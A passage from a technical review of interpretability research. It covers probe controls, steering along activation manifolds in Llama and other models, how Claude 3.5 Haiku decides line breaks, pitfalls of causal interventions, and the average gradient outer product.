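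In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, accuracy on the task began to rise only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly from the start, whereas a linear map's scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count this in favour of linear representations, but admit that they cannot formally justify doing so. Choosing a map remains a dilemma because linear maps may miss a nonlinear code, while unrestricted maps will find any algorithm we look for.

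In their own results, the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. This suggests one reply, which is that the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm that Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map that works only for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

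Geiger and colleagues also stress how hard it was to learn the maps in practice, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms tested on the paired-objects task. For that algorithm, even nonlinear maps stayed near 50 percent. The argument about prediction is more convincing. It gives us a way to reject a bad map, though not a way to decide in advance which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to that question to vary between systems and tasks.

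### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* shows that restricting the map to linear functions is not enough. Let g be a coordinate for the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Let s be a separate coordinate that makes the model prefer a singular verb when it is negative and a plural verb when it is positive. A linear map can mix the two:

u = g + s and v = g − s.

If a masculine and a feminine sentence both have singular subjects, s = −0.5 in both. Replacing u in the masculine sentence with u from the feminine one gives u = 0.5 and v = −0.5. Then s = (u − v)/2 = 0.5, so the model now prefers a plural verb. The model has no rule that makes verbs plural for feminine subjects, although the experiment appears to have found a variable that does this.

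Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map of this kind in a Pythia model. They then examined a benchmark's hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B stores whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Using a linear map, they found two dimensions that seemed to control the carry. But erasing both lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and with a similar map they could make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten.

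### When the data change

Testing on different data is a simple way to catch many of these errors. For example, the truthfulness classifiers of Cho and colleagues did worse than chance on a second set of questions. The lowest AUC, 0.18, is more informative than a result at chance, because reversing that classifier's answers would give an AUC of 0.82. The classifier had found something that separates correct from incorrect answers in both sets, but its sign flipped between them, which would not happen if it represented truth.

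### Features that are easy to overlook

A network can also rely heavily on a property whose signal is weak. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to report both a single input and whether the sum of four others is odd. It learned both tasks perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature (the single input) explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one (whether the sum is odd) only about 5 percent. The top two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one.

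Hard features have weaker signals partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap between the two shrank but did not disappear. Hard features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their signal over more dimensions. Rare features also had weaker signals, as did features that a transformer produced later in its output. In one experiment with object images, however, residual networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape took longer to learn.

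A linear probe on the whole layer can still find the hard feature, since the network's own output layer reads it linearly, but common shortcuts can make the probe miss it. Reducing the activations with PCA before probing may discard the feature. Penalising large weights, which helped when decoding years, also makes the feature harder to detect. With a tenth of the variance, its signal is about a third as large, so a probe needs weights about three times larger to read it.

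A failed probe does not rule out that a system uses the information, because a system can compute with information that no simple probe could read. Homomorphic encryption, an extreme example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers while keeping every intermediate result encrypted. Lampinen and colleagues note that this is too slow for many practical uses, so trained networks probably do nothing so extreme.

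### Controls to ask for

- Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw inputs. Only an improvement over both is evidence that the network learned to make the property easier to read.
- Split the data by word, name or place, so that the probe cannot succeed on the test set by memorising them.
- Give each word or name a random label, retrain the probe, and report the result beside the real one, along with the number of dimensions and training examples.
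- Compare a linear probe with at least one nonlinear probe, using several sizes of training set.
- Look for simpler properties that could explain the result, such as sequence similarity in DNA, and test the probe on examples that match in those properties.
- Test the probe, without retraining it, on data that someone collected in a different way.
- If the probe fails, try again with the whole activation and more data before concluding that the property is absent.
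- Before claiming that the network uses the property, change it in the activations, observe the output, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

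## Testing whether the network computes with the manifold

If a network uses a ring of weekdays to choose its answers, moving an activation along the ring from Monday to Thursday should make the network answer Tuesday and Wednesday on the way. Researchers call this intervention *steering*. A successful steering experiment shows that the network responds to the ring, which a probe cannot show. But it doesn't show that the network relies on the ring for ordinary inputs, because an edited activation can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that those inputs never trigger.

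### Along the curve or straight across

1. Fit a curve s(u) through the average activations for each value, where u is a position along the curve, such as an angle.
2. Choose a start u₀ and an end u₁.
3. For several values of t from 0 to 1, replace the activation with s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁), run the remaining layers and record the output probabilities.
4. Repeat with points on the straight line (1 − t)s(u₀) + ts(u₁).

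The straight line is the usual way to steer, since it amounts to adding a growing multiple of one fixed vector.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart. Every point on the arc between them is at radius 1, but the midpoint of the straight line between them is cos 77.1° = 0.22 from the centre, in a region where the network has seen no data. The arc's midpoint is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday. The line's midpoint is 0.81 from those two days and 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, so an activation there doesn't clearly represent any day.

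On a flat ring, the straight line from Monday to Thursday might still give the days in the right order. If later layers score each day by its dot product with the activation, then at the line's midpoint Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20 each, and Monday and Thursday 0.05. The order is right, but the differences are small, and the ripples in real rings can change it. Suppose, for example, that the similarity between two days halves with each day of separation. Monday and Thursday then score (1 + 0.125)/2 = 0.56 at the midpoint, while Tuesday and Wednesday score (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.38, so the answer jumps from Monday straight to Thursday.

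### Weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", grouped them by correct answer, and averaged each group's last-token activations at layer 28 of 32. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages in the top 64 principal components.

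They fitted a second curve to the outputs. When the answer is Friday, Llama gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the output probabilities for the seven days also form a loop. To compare a steered output p with the nearest point q on this loop, they used the distance

−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical, and added it up over 50 points along each path.

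| Concept | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, straight line | Total departure from natural outputs, curve | Same, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from each value to the next. Steering along straight lines made it jump between values that are not neighbours, and near the middle some unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. The weekday totals are small, though. A total of 0.93 over 50 points averages 0.019, which corresponds to a 98 percent overlap with natural outputs. The deviation was probably concentrated near the middle of the line.

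Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. The other three concepts showed similar gaps, but their searches included a small penalty that kept the activations' lengths close to those at the ends of the path. A straight line cuts inside a ring, so this penalty favours paths that bulge outwards. The weekday search had no such penalty, so it gives the clearest evidence of the four.

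Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* presents the match between the two curves as a precise correspondence between what models represent and what they do. But the match is less surprising at layer 28 than it would be at an earlier layer, because only a few layers remain, the chosen token has to produce the answer, and the concept is the answer itself. Activations for similar answers should be close together there, however the model added the days.

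The comparison between the two ways of steering is also uneven. When steering along the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the top 64 components of each prompt's activation and kept the rest. When steering along the straight line, they replaced the whole activation, so some of the damage may come from losing the other components. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 components would separate this damage from any caused by the straight path itself.

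The arcs between days are also probably not natural, since Gupta and colleagues found evidence for seven separate states. If the states are separate at layer 28, the points between Monday and Tuesday are artificial too. Smooth answers at those points would show that the later layers interpolate sensibly, but not that Llama ever represents a time between the two days.

A task with invented geometry gives better evidence that the shapes are more than a record of word counts. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk on the grid. The training text could not have contained this layout, but the activations formed a curved sheet that matched it. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row of the words Llama predicted but barely changed their column.

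### A car on a hill

The same researchers trained a small network on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car must climb out of a valley. The network receives a picture and an action (push left, push right or do nothing) and predicts the next picture. Its encoder turns each picture into 64 numbers, and these numbers trace a curve as the car moves.

The curve bends so much that pictures of the car at the left wall and near the goal have activations close together. Distance along the curve therefore reflects the car's position much better than straight-line distance, which had a correlation of only 0.06 with distance between outputs. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve, the predicted pictures showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. Goodfire adds that some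 straight lines cross another part of the curve, and the car then appears at the position represented there.

The pictures are the main evidence here. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.996 between distances on the activation curve and distances on an output curve. But they calculated these "outputs" from the distances between activations and points on the activation curve, which nearly guaranteed a high correlation.

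### Steering an estimate of a mean

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that the model has to infer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. With σ fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve as μ increased from 300 to 700.

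The researchers then tried to move the estimated mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations halfway along the straight line to those for 700 produced the right mean but made the distribution much too wide. Following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

The task itself does not require a curve. A normal distribution scores each number x by

−(x − μ)²/2σ² = −x²/2σ² + μx/2σ² · 2 − μ²/2σ².

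The last term is the same for every x, so it does not affect the probabilities. The middle term, μx/σ², is proportional to μ. A network that computed these scores exactly could therefore store the mean along a straight line, and the midpoint between 300 and 700 would give a mean of 500 with the correct spread. The curvature comes from how Llama represents the mean, which makes the failure of the straight line more informative.

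Wide distributions can still be natural for Llama. Sarfati and colleagues also switched the true mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution widened and needed about 300 more tokens to narrow again. The widening is reasonable because the first few numbers after the switch aren't enough to establish what has changed. Following the curve is better for setting a new mean with a fixed spread, but the model doesn't follow it when the evidence changes.

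An independent researcher repeated the experiments in 2026 and found the same difference between the two ways of steering. Sarfati and colleagues had also trained a single probe to classify activations by their mean, with one direction for each mean, and reported that interpolating between the directions for other means predicted the direction for a given mean well. In the repetition, these predictions were much worse, even with the original code. The result of steering along the activation curve does not depend on them.

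### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

In the experiments so far, researchers changed either the answer or something very close to it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the most complete study of a network computing with manifolds, instead follows several quantities from the input to the decision. The model's task is to continue text whose lines have a maximum width. It receives tokens without being told how many characters each one contains, so it has to count the characters itself.

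*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* illustrates this with a passage whose lines hold at most 50 characters. The last line ends with "also called" and is 42 characters long. If the passage is about element 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters and fits. If the passage is about element 13, the next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line first.

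Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens, do most of the character counting. A head in the first layer attends to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones. Its output reflects the number of tokens since the newline times an average length of about four characters, adjusted if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum is a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

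The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components contain 95 percent of its variance. A linear probe for the count has an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

**Comparing the count with the width.** Newline tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line that has just ended. An attention head transforms the current token with one matrix and an earlier token with another, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token gets. If the count and width were each represented by a single number, i and k, the dot product would be a multiple of i·k, so it would grow with the count and could not show when the two were close.

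A ring makes the comparison possible. If count i is at angle θᵢ and width k at angle θₖ, a head that rotates the count by φ produces the score

cos(θₖ − θᵢ − φ).

This is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, whatever the width. The researchers found heads in Haiku that do something very similar with the six-dimensional curve. These heads attend strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full.

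The network could use a closed curve made of waves this way, because each wave traces a circle in its own plane, and a matrix that rotates all the planes at once can slide the curve along itself. Haiku's curve is close to this form, so the ripples that make such curves hard to interpret in a plot may be useful to the network. Most bent curves could not be used this way, because no matrix slides them along themselves.

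One such head is not enough. One of them, for example, gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku has several, each with a different offset, and together they distinguish all the values that matter. The sum of their outputs traces a curve as the number of remaining characters changes, and two components account for 92 percent of its variance.

Late in the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Suppose for simplicity that the activation is i·r + j·ℓ, where i is the remaining space, j is the length of the next word including its space, and r and ℓ are perpendicular unit vectors. A neuron with weights r − ℓ then computes i − j. With 8 characters left, this gives 8 − 9 = −1 for "aluminum", so the line should break, and 8 − 4 = 4 for "tin", which fits. On real text, a flat boundary of this kind predicted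 newlines with an AUC of 0.91.

The researchers deleted the subspace that represents the character count at an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline, and deleting random subspaces of the same size did not have this effect. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" passage by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Both experiments also worked for the space remaining on the line.

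These tests are stronger than steering weekdays in layer 28 because the model does not give the count as an answer. Changing the count has the right effect only if later layers compare it with the width and the next word.

The researchers also looked for text that would interfere with the counting heads. In files that list changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to restart the count, and some heads attend to them as they would to a newline. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction.

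Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested had a moderate effect on the newline prediction. The few that seriously disrupted it were mostly symbols from code, such as ">>" and "}}". The disruption correlated with how much the sequence diverted the heads' attention. This experiment edits only text, so the activations are not artificial.

The researchers found the curve only after using a sparse dictionary, similar to the sparse autoencoders above, to learn what to look for. Their first attempts with probes and interventions failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities, and they did not expect the line width to be stored only at newlines. The dictionary has ten features for the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Usually two are active at a time, and interpolating between them reproduces the curve well, so the features and the curve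 describe the same mechanism.

The features and the curve therefore describe the same representation. The comparison with the line width can be described as a long list of links between count features and width features, or as one rotation of the curve. The researchers call the extra length of the first description a "complexity tax". But they could draw the curve only because they knew which number it represented, and they relied on features alone for the parts of the computation that involve meaning.

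The account does not explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can change the output through a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Makelov and colleagues drew attention to this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In a version of their example, a network with input x has three hidden neurons,

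h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network really uses only h₃. The first neuron follows the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but never changes.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 but replace the hidden activations' component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run on x = 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The copied information comes from the first neuron but affects the output through the second, which is normally inactive. The edit therefore works even though this direction doesn't normally carry the input to the output.

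The paper proposes two checks. The first removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. In the example, this leaves h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the apparent success disappears. The second measures how much natural activations vary along the remaining part. Here they do not vary at all.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed both that a real model's apparent success came from a dormant pathway and how common such cases are. The example still shows that a successful edit can be misleading, but how often this happens has to be measured.

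### Activations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined the more general problem that interventions can move activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce a point outside the natural range unless that range is a box lined up with the axes. They also measured such departures for three common methods in language models, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder.

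Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the change. If a layer multiplies activations by W, adding any v with Wv = 0 has no effect on its output. But a change can also activate something new. One neuron in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The neuron's output is zero for both natural examples of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and for both examples of class B. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B example (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the neuron's output to 0.5, which alone makes the network answer A. The same edit also makes the network answer A for the other class B example, but through a neuron that natural examples of A do use. Judged by the network's answers, the edit looks equally successful in both cases.

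One remedy is to keep edited activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues reduced the gap between the two in a Llama-based model by adding a penalty during the search for a subspace, without making the interventions less accurate. They warn that this lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well distance from natural activations identifies interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off revealed which interventions had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying successes that came from a planted pathway. This is worse than chance, meaning that these successes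 tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successes were.

This matters for steering along manifolds. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting the manifold to natural activations helps rule out the kind of meaningless solutions that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps. It probably does, because the fit doesn't use the output and so can't be optimized to find a pathway that gives the desired answer. But staying close to natural activations at the edited layer does not guarantee that later layers behave naturally.

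Liu and Chen had more success with a test on the later layers. They reran each intervention with every later neuron limited to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, the test had an AUC of at least 0.82 in every model. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

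In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one experiment on unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did, but the researchers had barred the search from the most likely directions. Gross failures of this kind therefore seem rare unless the search is pushed towards them, but the test would miss many subtler ones.

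### Separating use from susceptibility

A network is *susceptible* to an edit if the edit changes its output. It *uses* a manifold if natural changes in the concept affect the output through that manifold. The simplest way to get a reference for natural changes is to copy the entire activation from a run on another input, since the network computed that activation itself and copying it requires no fitting.

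In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared this reference with distributed alignment search (DAS), a standard way to train the subspace that gets copied. On film reviews in a small Qwen model, copying one trained direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole activation.

A short calculation explains how a part can have more effect than the whole. For small changes, the output changes by about g·Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two activations and g is the gradient of the output. If Δ is the sum of two perpendicular parts, their effects add up:

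g·Δ = g·Δ₁ + g·Δ₂.

If copying the whole activation has an effect of 1 and copying only the part along the trained direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2, so the trained direction leaves out whatever pushes the other way. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the natural effect instead of making the new answer as likely as possible, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual training, DAS even found effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, a clear sign that the network can be susceptible to changes along a direction it doesn't use.

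If the same information is also present at other tokens, copying one activation as the reference can have little effect even though the network uses that information. Researchers then need to copy the activations at several positions together.

Each of these observations makes a different alternative to use less likely:

| Observation | Alternative it counts against |
|---|---|
| Copying a whole natural activation changes the output at least as much as the edit | The edit has an effect of its own making |
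| Deleting the subspace harms only predictions that need the concept | The network ignores the subspace, or any deletion would do as much harm |
| Changing an intermediate quantity changes several later answers by the right amounts | The edit only writes an answer into the output |
| Later neurons stay within their normal range for that answer | A dormant pathway produced the answer |
| Text chosen to confuse the mechanism causes the predicted errors | The mechanism operates only on edited activations |

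The line-breaking study provides direct evidence of the second, third and fifth kinds, and identifies the heads that read the curve. For weekdays, changing the day in the question is a stricter test than steering the answer. Moving "Monday" one day along the ring should change the answer to "two days after Monday" from Wednesday to Thursday, and the answer to "five days after Monday" from Saturday to Sunday. Engels and colleagues had already written points on the ring directly into activations in 2024. A complete account would also need to find the heads or neurons that turn a position on the ring and a number of days into a new position.

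## Reading compressed directions from gradients

If the slope of a network's output along some direction is zero at every input, the network ignores that direction. Input gradients can therefore show compression, meaning insensitivity to irrelevant directions. They are harder to interpret when the data never vary along a direction, because training may do nothing to control the slope along it. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, are an exception because training fixes their behaviour just off the data manifold, and that behaviour reveals the manifold's dimension.

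### The average gradient outer product

A single gradient describes the network at a single input. To summarise many inputs, take the gradient g at each one, form the matrix ggᵀ (whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ), and average these matrices:

A = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

This matrix A is the *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP. For any unit vector z, zᵀAz is the average squared slope of f along z. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which small changes affect the output most. If an eigenvector has eigenvalue zero, f has zero slope along it at every input in the average.

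For f = (x₁ + x₂)², with x₁ and x₂ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂) · (1, 1). Every entry of the AGOP matrix A is therefore the average of 4(x₁ + x₂)², which is 8 because the average of (x₁ + x₂)² is 2. Multiplying A by (1, 1) gives (16, 16), so the eigenvalue along (1, 1) is 16. Multiplying A by (1, −1) gives zero, so the AGOP recovers (1, 1) as the one direction f depends on. PCA on the inputs could not find this direction, because the inputs vary equally in all directions. Averaging the gradients would not work either, because positive and negative values of x₁ + x₂ cancel.

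The AGOP finds only flat subspaces. The function x₁² + x₂² depends on a single number, the distance from the origin, but its gradient is 2(x₁, x₂) and both eigenvalues of its AGOP are 4. Counting nonzero eigenvalues therefore gives two relevant directions, just as PCA finds two dimensions for a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve.

### Do the weights mirror the AGOP?

The first layer of a network multiplies the input by a matrix W, so ‖Wz‖² = zᵀWᵀWz measures how strongly that layer responds to a direction z. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) conjectured that training makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP. They called this the *Neural Feature Ansatz* and extended it to later layers by taking gradients with respect to each layer's input.

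The chain rule guarantees some connection between the two matrices. The input gradient is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to Wx, so the slope is zero in any direction that W maps to zero. The ansatz is a much stronger claim because it also requires the relative sizes to match in every direction.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by training networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW, so this correlation applies to what changed during training. In four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation for the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.

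They also used the AGOP to find which parts of an image a network relied on. One network detected lipstick with 90.8 percent accuracy, but its AGOP was concentrated on the eyes. Giving every face in the test set the same person's lips lowered the accuracy by only 3.7 points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.2 points. These replacements are interventions, so they are better evidence than the AGOP alone that the network relied on the eyes. It probably did so because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

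### When the ansatz fails

The relation depends on depth. Consider a linear network with five layers, each of which doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged. For the first layer, WᵀW has eigenvalues of 4 and 1. The whole network multiplies the first direction by 2⁵ = 32, so the AGOP has eigenvalues of 32² = 1,024 and 1. The two matrices match only after taking the fifth root of the AGOP. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that linear networks with L layers satisfy

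WᵀW = A^(1/L)

throughout idealised training, provided that neighbouring layers start out balanced in size. If they do not, weight decay (a penalty that shrinks all weights) brings the two sides together exponentially fast.

With nonlinear layers, there may be no exponent that makes the AGOP proportional to WᵀW. Tansley and colleagues give the example f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which a network with two neurons computes exactly. Its WᵀW is the identity matrix. If the inputs are equally likely to fall in each quadrant, the AGOP has eigenvalues of ¾ along (1, 1) and ¼ along (1, −1), and no power of it is a multiple of the identity. The mismatch is mild, since the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.89. Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and no effect on the output makes the match perfect, so a perfect match does not show that every weight affects the output.

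Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, constructed a much larger failure. Their target function is

0.02 · x₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are exactly (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the slope is 0.02 along x₁ and x₂ and zero along x₃ and x₄. Averaged over all inputs, the squared slope is about 0.0004 for x₁ and 0.00002 for x₃. But the network also has to fit the rare inputs, and the term x₃x₄ has a coefficient 50 times larger, so most of the weight goes to x₃ and x₄. After training, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.07. Both matrices are correct descriptions: the AGOP describes the network's sensitivity at typical inputs, and the weights describe the function it can compute on all of them.

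Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the conjecture with an equation that they can prove. Training with weight decay of strength λ reaches a stationary point when

λW + (1/n) Σ (∂ℓᵢ/∂(Wxᵢ)) xᵢᵀ = 0,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns the derivative with respect to Wxᵢ into the derivative with respect to xᵢ, which gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ ∇ₓℓᵢ xᵢᵀ.

In the constructed example, the right-hand side had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW. The equation requires weight decay and holds only at the end of training. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two sides were weakly correlated for most of training and then suddenly matched. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also show that, for a common class of models, the AGOP and a close variant of their matrix are sums of the same terms with different weightings. In one arithmetic task, the weightings were almost proportional, which may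 explain why the ansatz usually works.

### Recursive feature machines

Computing an AGOP requires only a function with gradients, so it works for models that have no layers. Kernel regression, for example, predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example, and the measure of similarity is fixed in advance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the AGOP to make this measure adapt to the data. They called the result a *recursive feature machine*:

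1. Fit kernel regression with the ordinary distance between inputs.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function at the training inputs, and call it M.
3. Fit again, measuring the squared distance between x and x′ as (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

If the first fit to (x₁ + x₂)² is accurate, every entry of M is 8, and the new squared distance is 8 times the squared difference in x₁ + x₂. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are now zero distance apart, so the label of one also counts as evidence about the other.

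Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared these methods on 120 tabular data sets. Recursive feature machines averaged 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 83.7 percent for the same kernel without feature learning. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the ansatz and the algorithm to image networks by computing the AGOP on small patches.

It is not obvious that the first step should help, because a poor fit could have misleading gradients. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that the gradients can be right while the predictions are still bad. They assume that the label depends on the d input coordinates only through a few directions, and that the dependence is polynomial. One of their test functions is

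y = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, with z = u·x,

where u is an unknown direction. Kernel regression needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn the fourth-degree term, which is 100 million for d = 100. With about d^1.5 examples, or 1,000, it learns little more than the linear part, u·x, and misses about half the variance. But the gradient of u·x is u at every input, so the top eigenvector of the AGOP is already close to the right direction.

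The proof requires the part of the function that the first fit can learn to depend on every relevant direction. If y had no linear term, the guarantee would not cover a fit with 1,000 examples. The relevant directions also must not be concentrated too heavily in a few coordinates, though the experiments suggest that recovery works under broader conditions. Zhu and colleagues prove that one update of M stretches the relevant directions relative to the others. Further rounds made the predictions much better in their experiments, but they have not proved that this improvement should occur.

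### Directions that matter and directions in the data

In that theorem, the inputs are spread evenly over all combinations of +1 and −1. Unlike photographs, they vary in every direction, so a wrong slope in any direction causes errors on the data.

The top eigenvector of a function's AGOP can point in a direction the task doesn't depend on. Suppose x₂ = 0 in all the data. The functions f = x₁ and f = x₁ + 100x₂ then agree on every data point, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). The top eigenvector of the second function's AGOP is within 0.6 degrees of the x₂ axis, along which the data never vary.

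Weight decay solves this particular problem. In the equation proved by Boix-Adsera and colleagues, every term on the right ends in xᵢᵀ. If a direction v is perpendicular to all the training inputs, multiplying both sides by v gives WᵀWv = 0, and therefore Wv = 0, so moving an input along v does not change the trained network's output. However, this argument does not apply to directions inside the linear span of the data. Natural images curve through a large part of pixel space, so most directions that leave the manifold are probably inside that span.

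Researchers often display a classifier's gradients as heat maps to explain which pixels influenced a decision, but these maps tend to look like noise. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a map is more meaningful the more it lies in the tangent space of the data manifold. The paper measures how much of a classifier's gradient lies in that space.

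To test this, they needed images with a known tangent space. They trained a generator on handwritten digits and used it to make a new set of digits, each with 1,024 pixels and controlled by 10 numbers. Differentiating the generator gives the ten tangent directions at every image. They then trained a classifier on the new digits and divided the length of the gradient's tangent part by the length of the whole gradient. Squaring this ratio gives the share of the squared gradient that lies along the data:

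| Vector | Tangent length ÷ total length | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient × pixel brightness | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to cause mistakes, so it teaches a network to resist small changes.

About 90 percent of the ordinary network's squared gradient lies off the manifold, but it is spread over 1,014 normal directions, compared with only ten tangent ones. The average squared slope per direction is about 11 times larger along the manifold than off it, and almost 90 times larger after adversarial training. Ordinary training therefore made the network relatively insensitive to each normal direction, but together the normal directions still dominate the heat map.

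High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's gradients lie in the tangent space of the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can have zero test error while its gradient lies in the tangent space for almost half the data and is perpendicular to it for almost all the rest.

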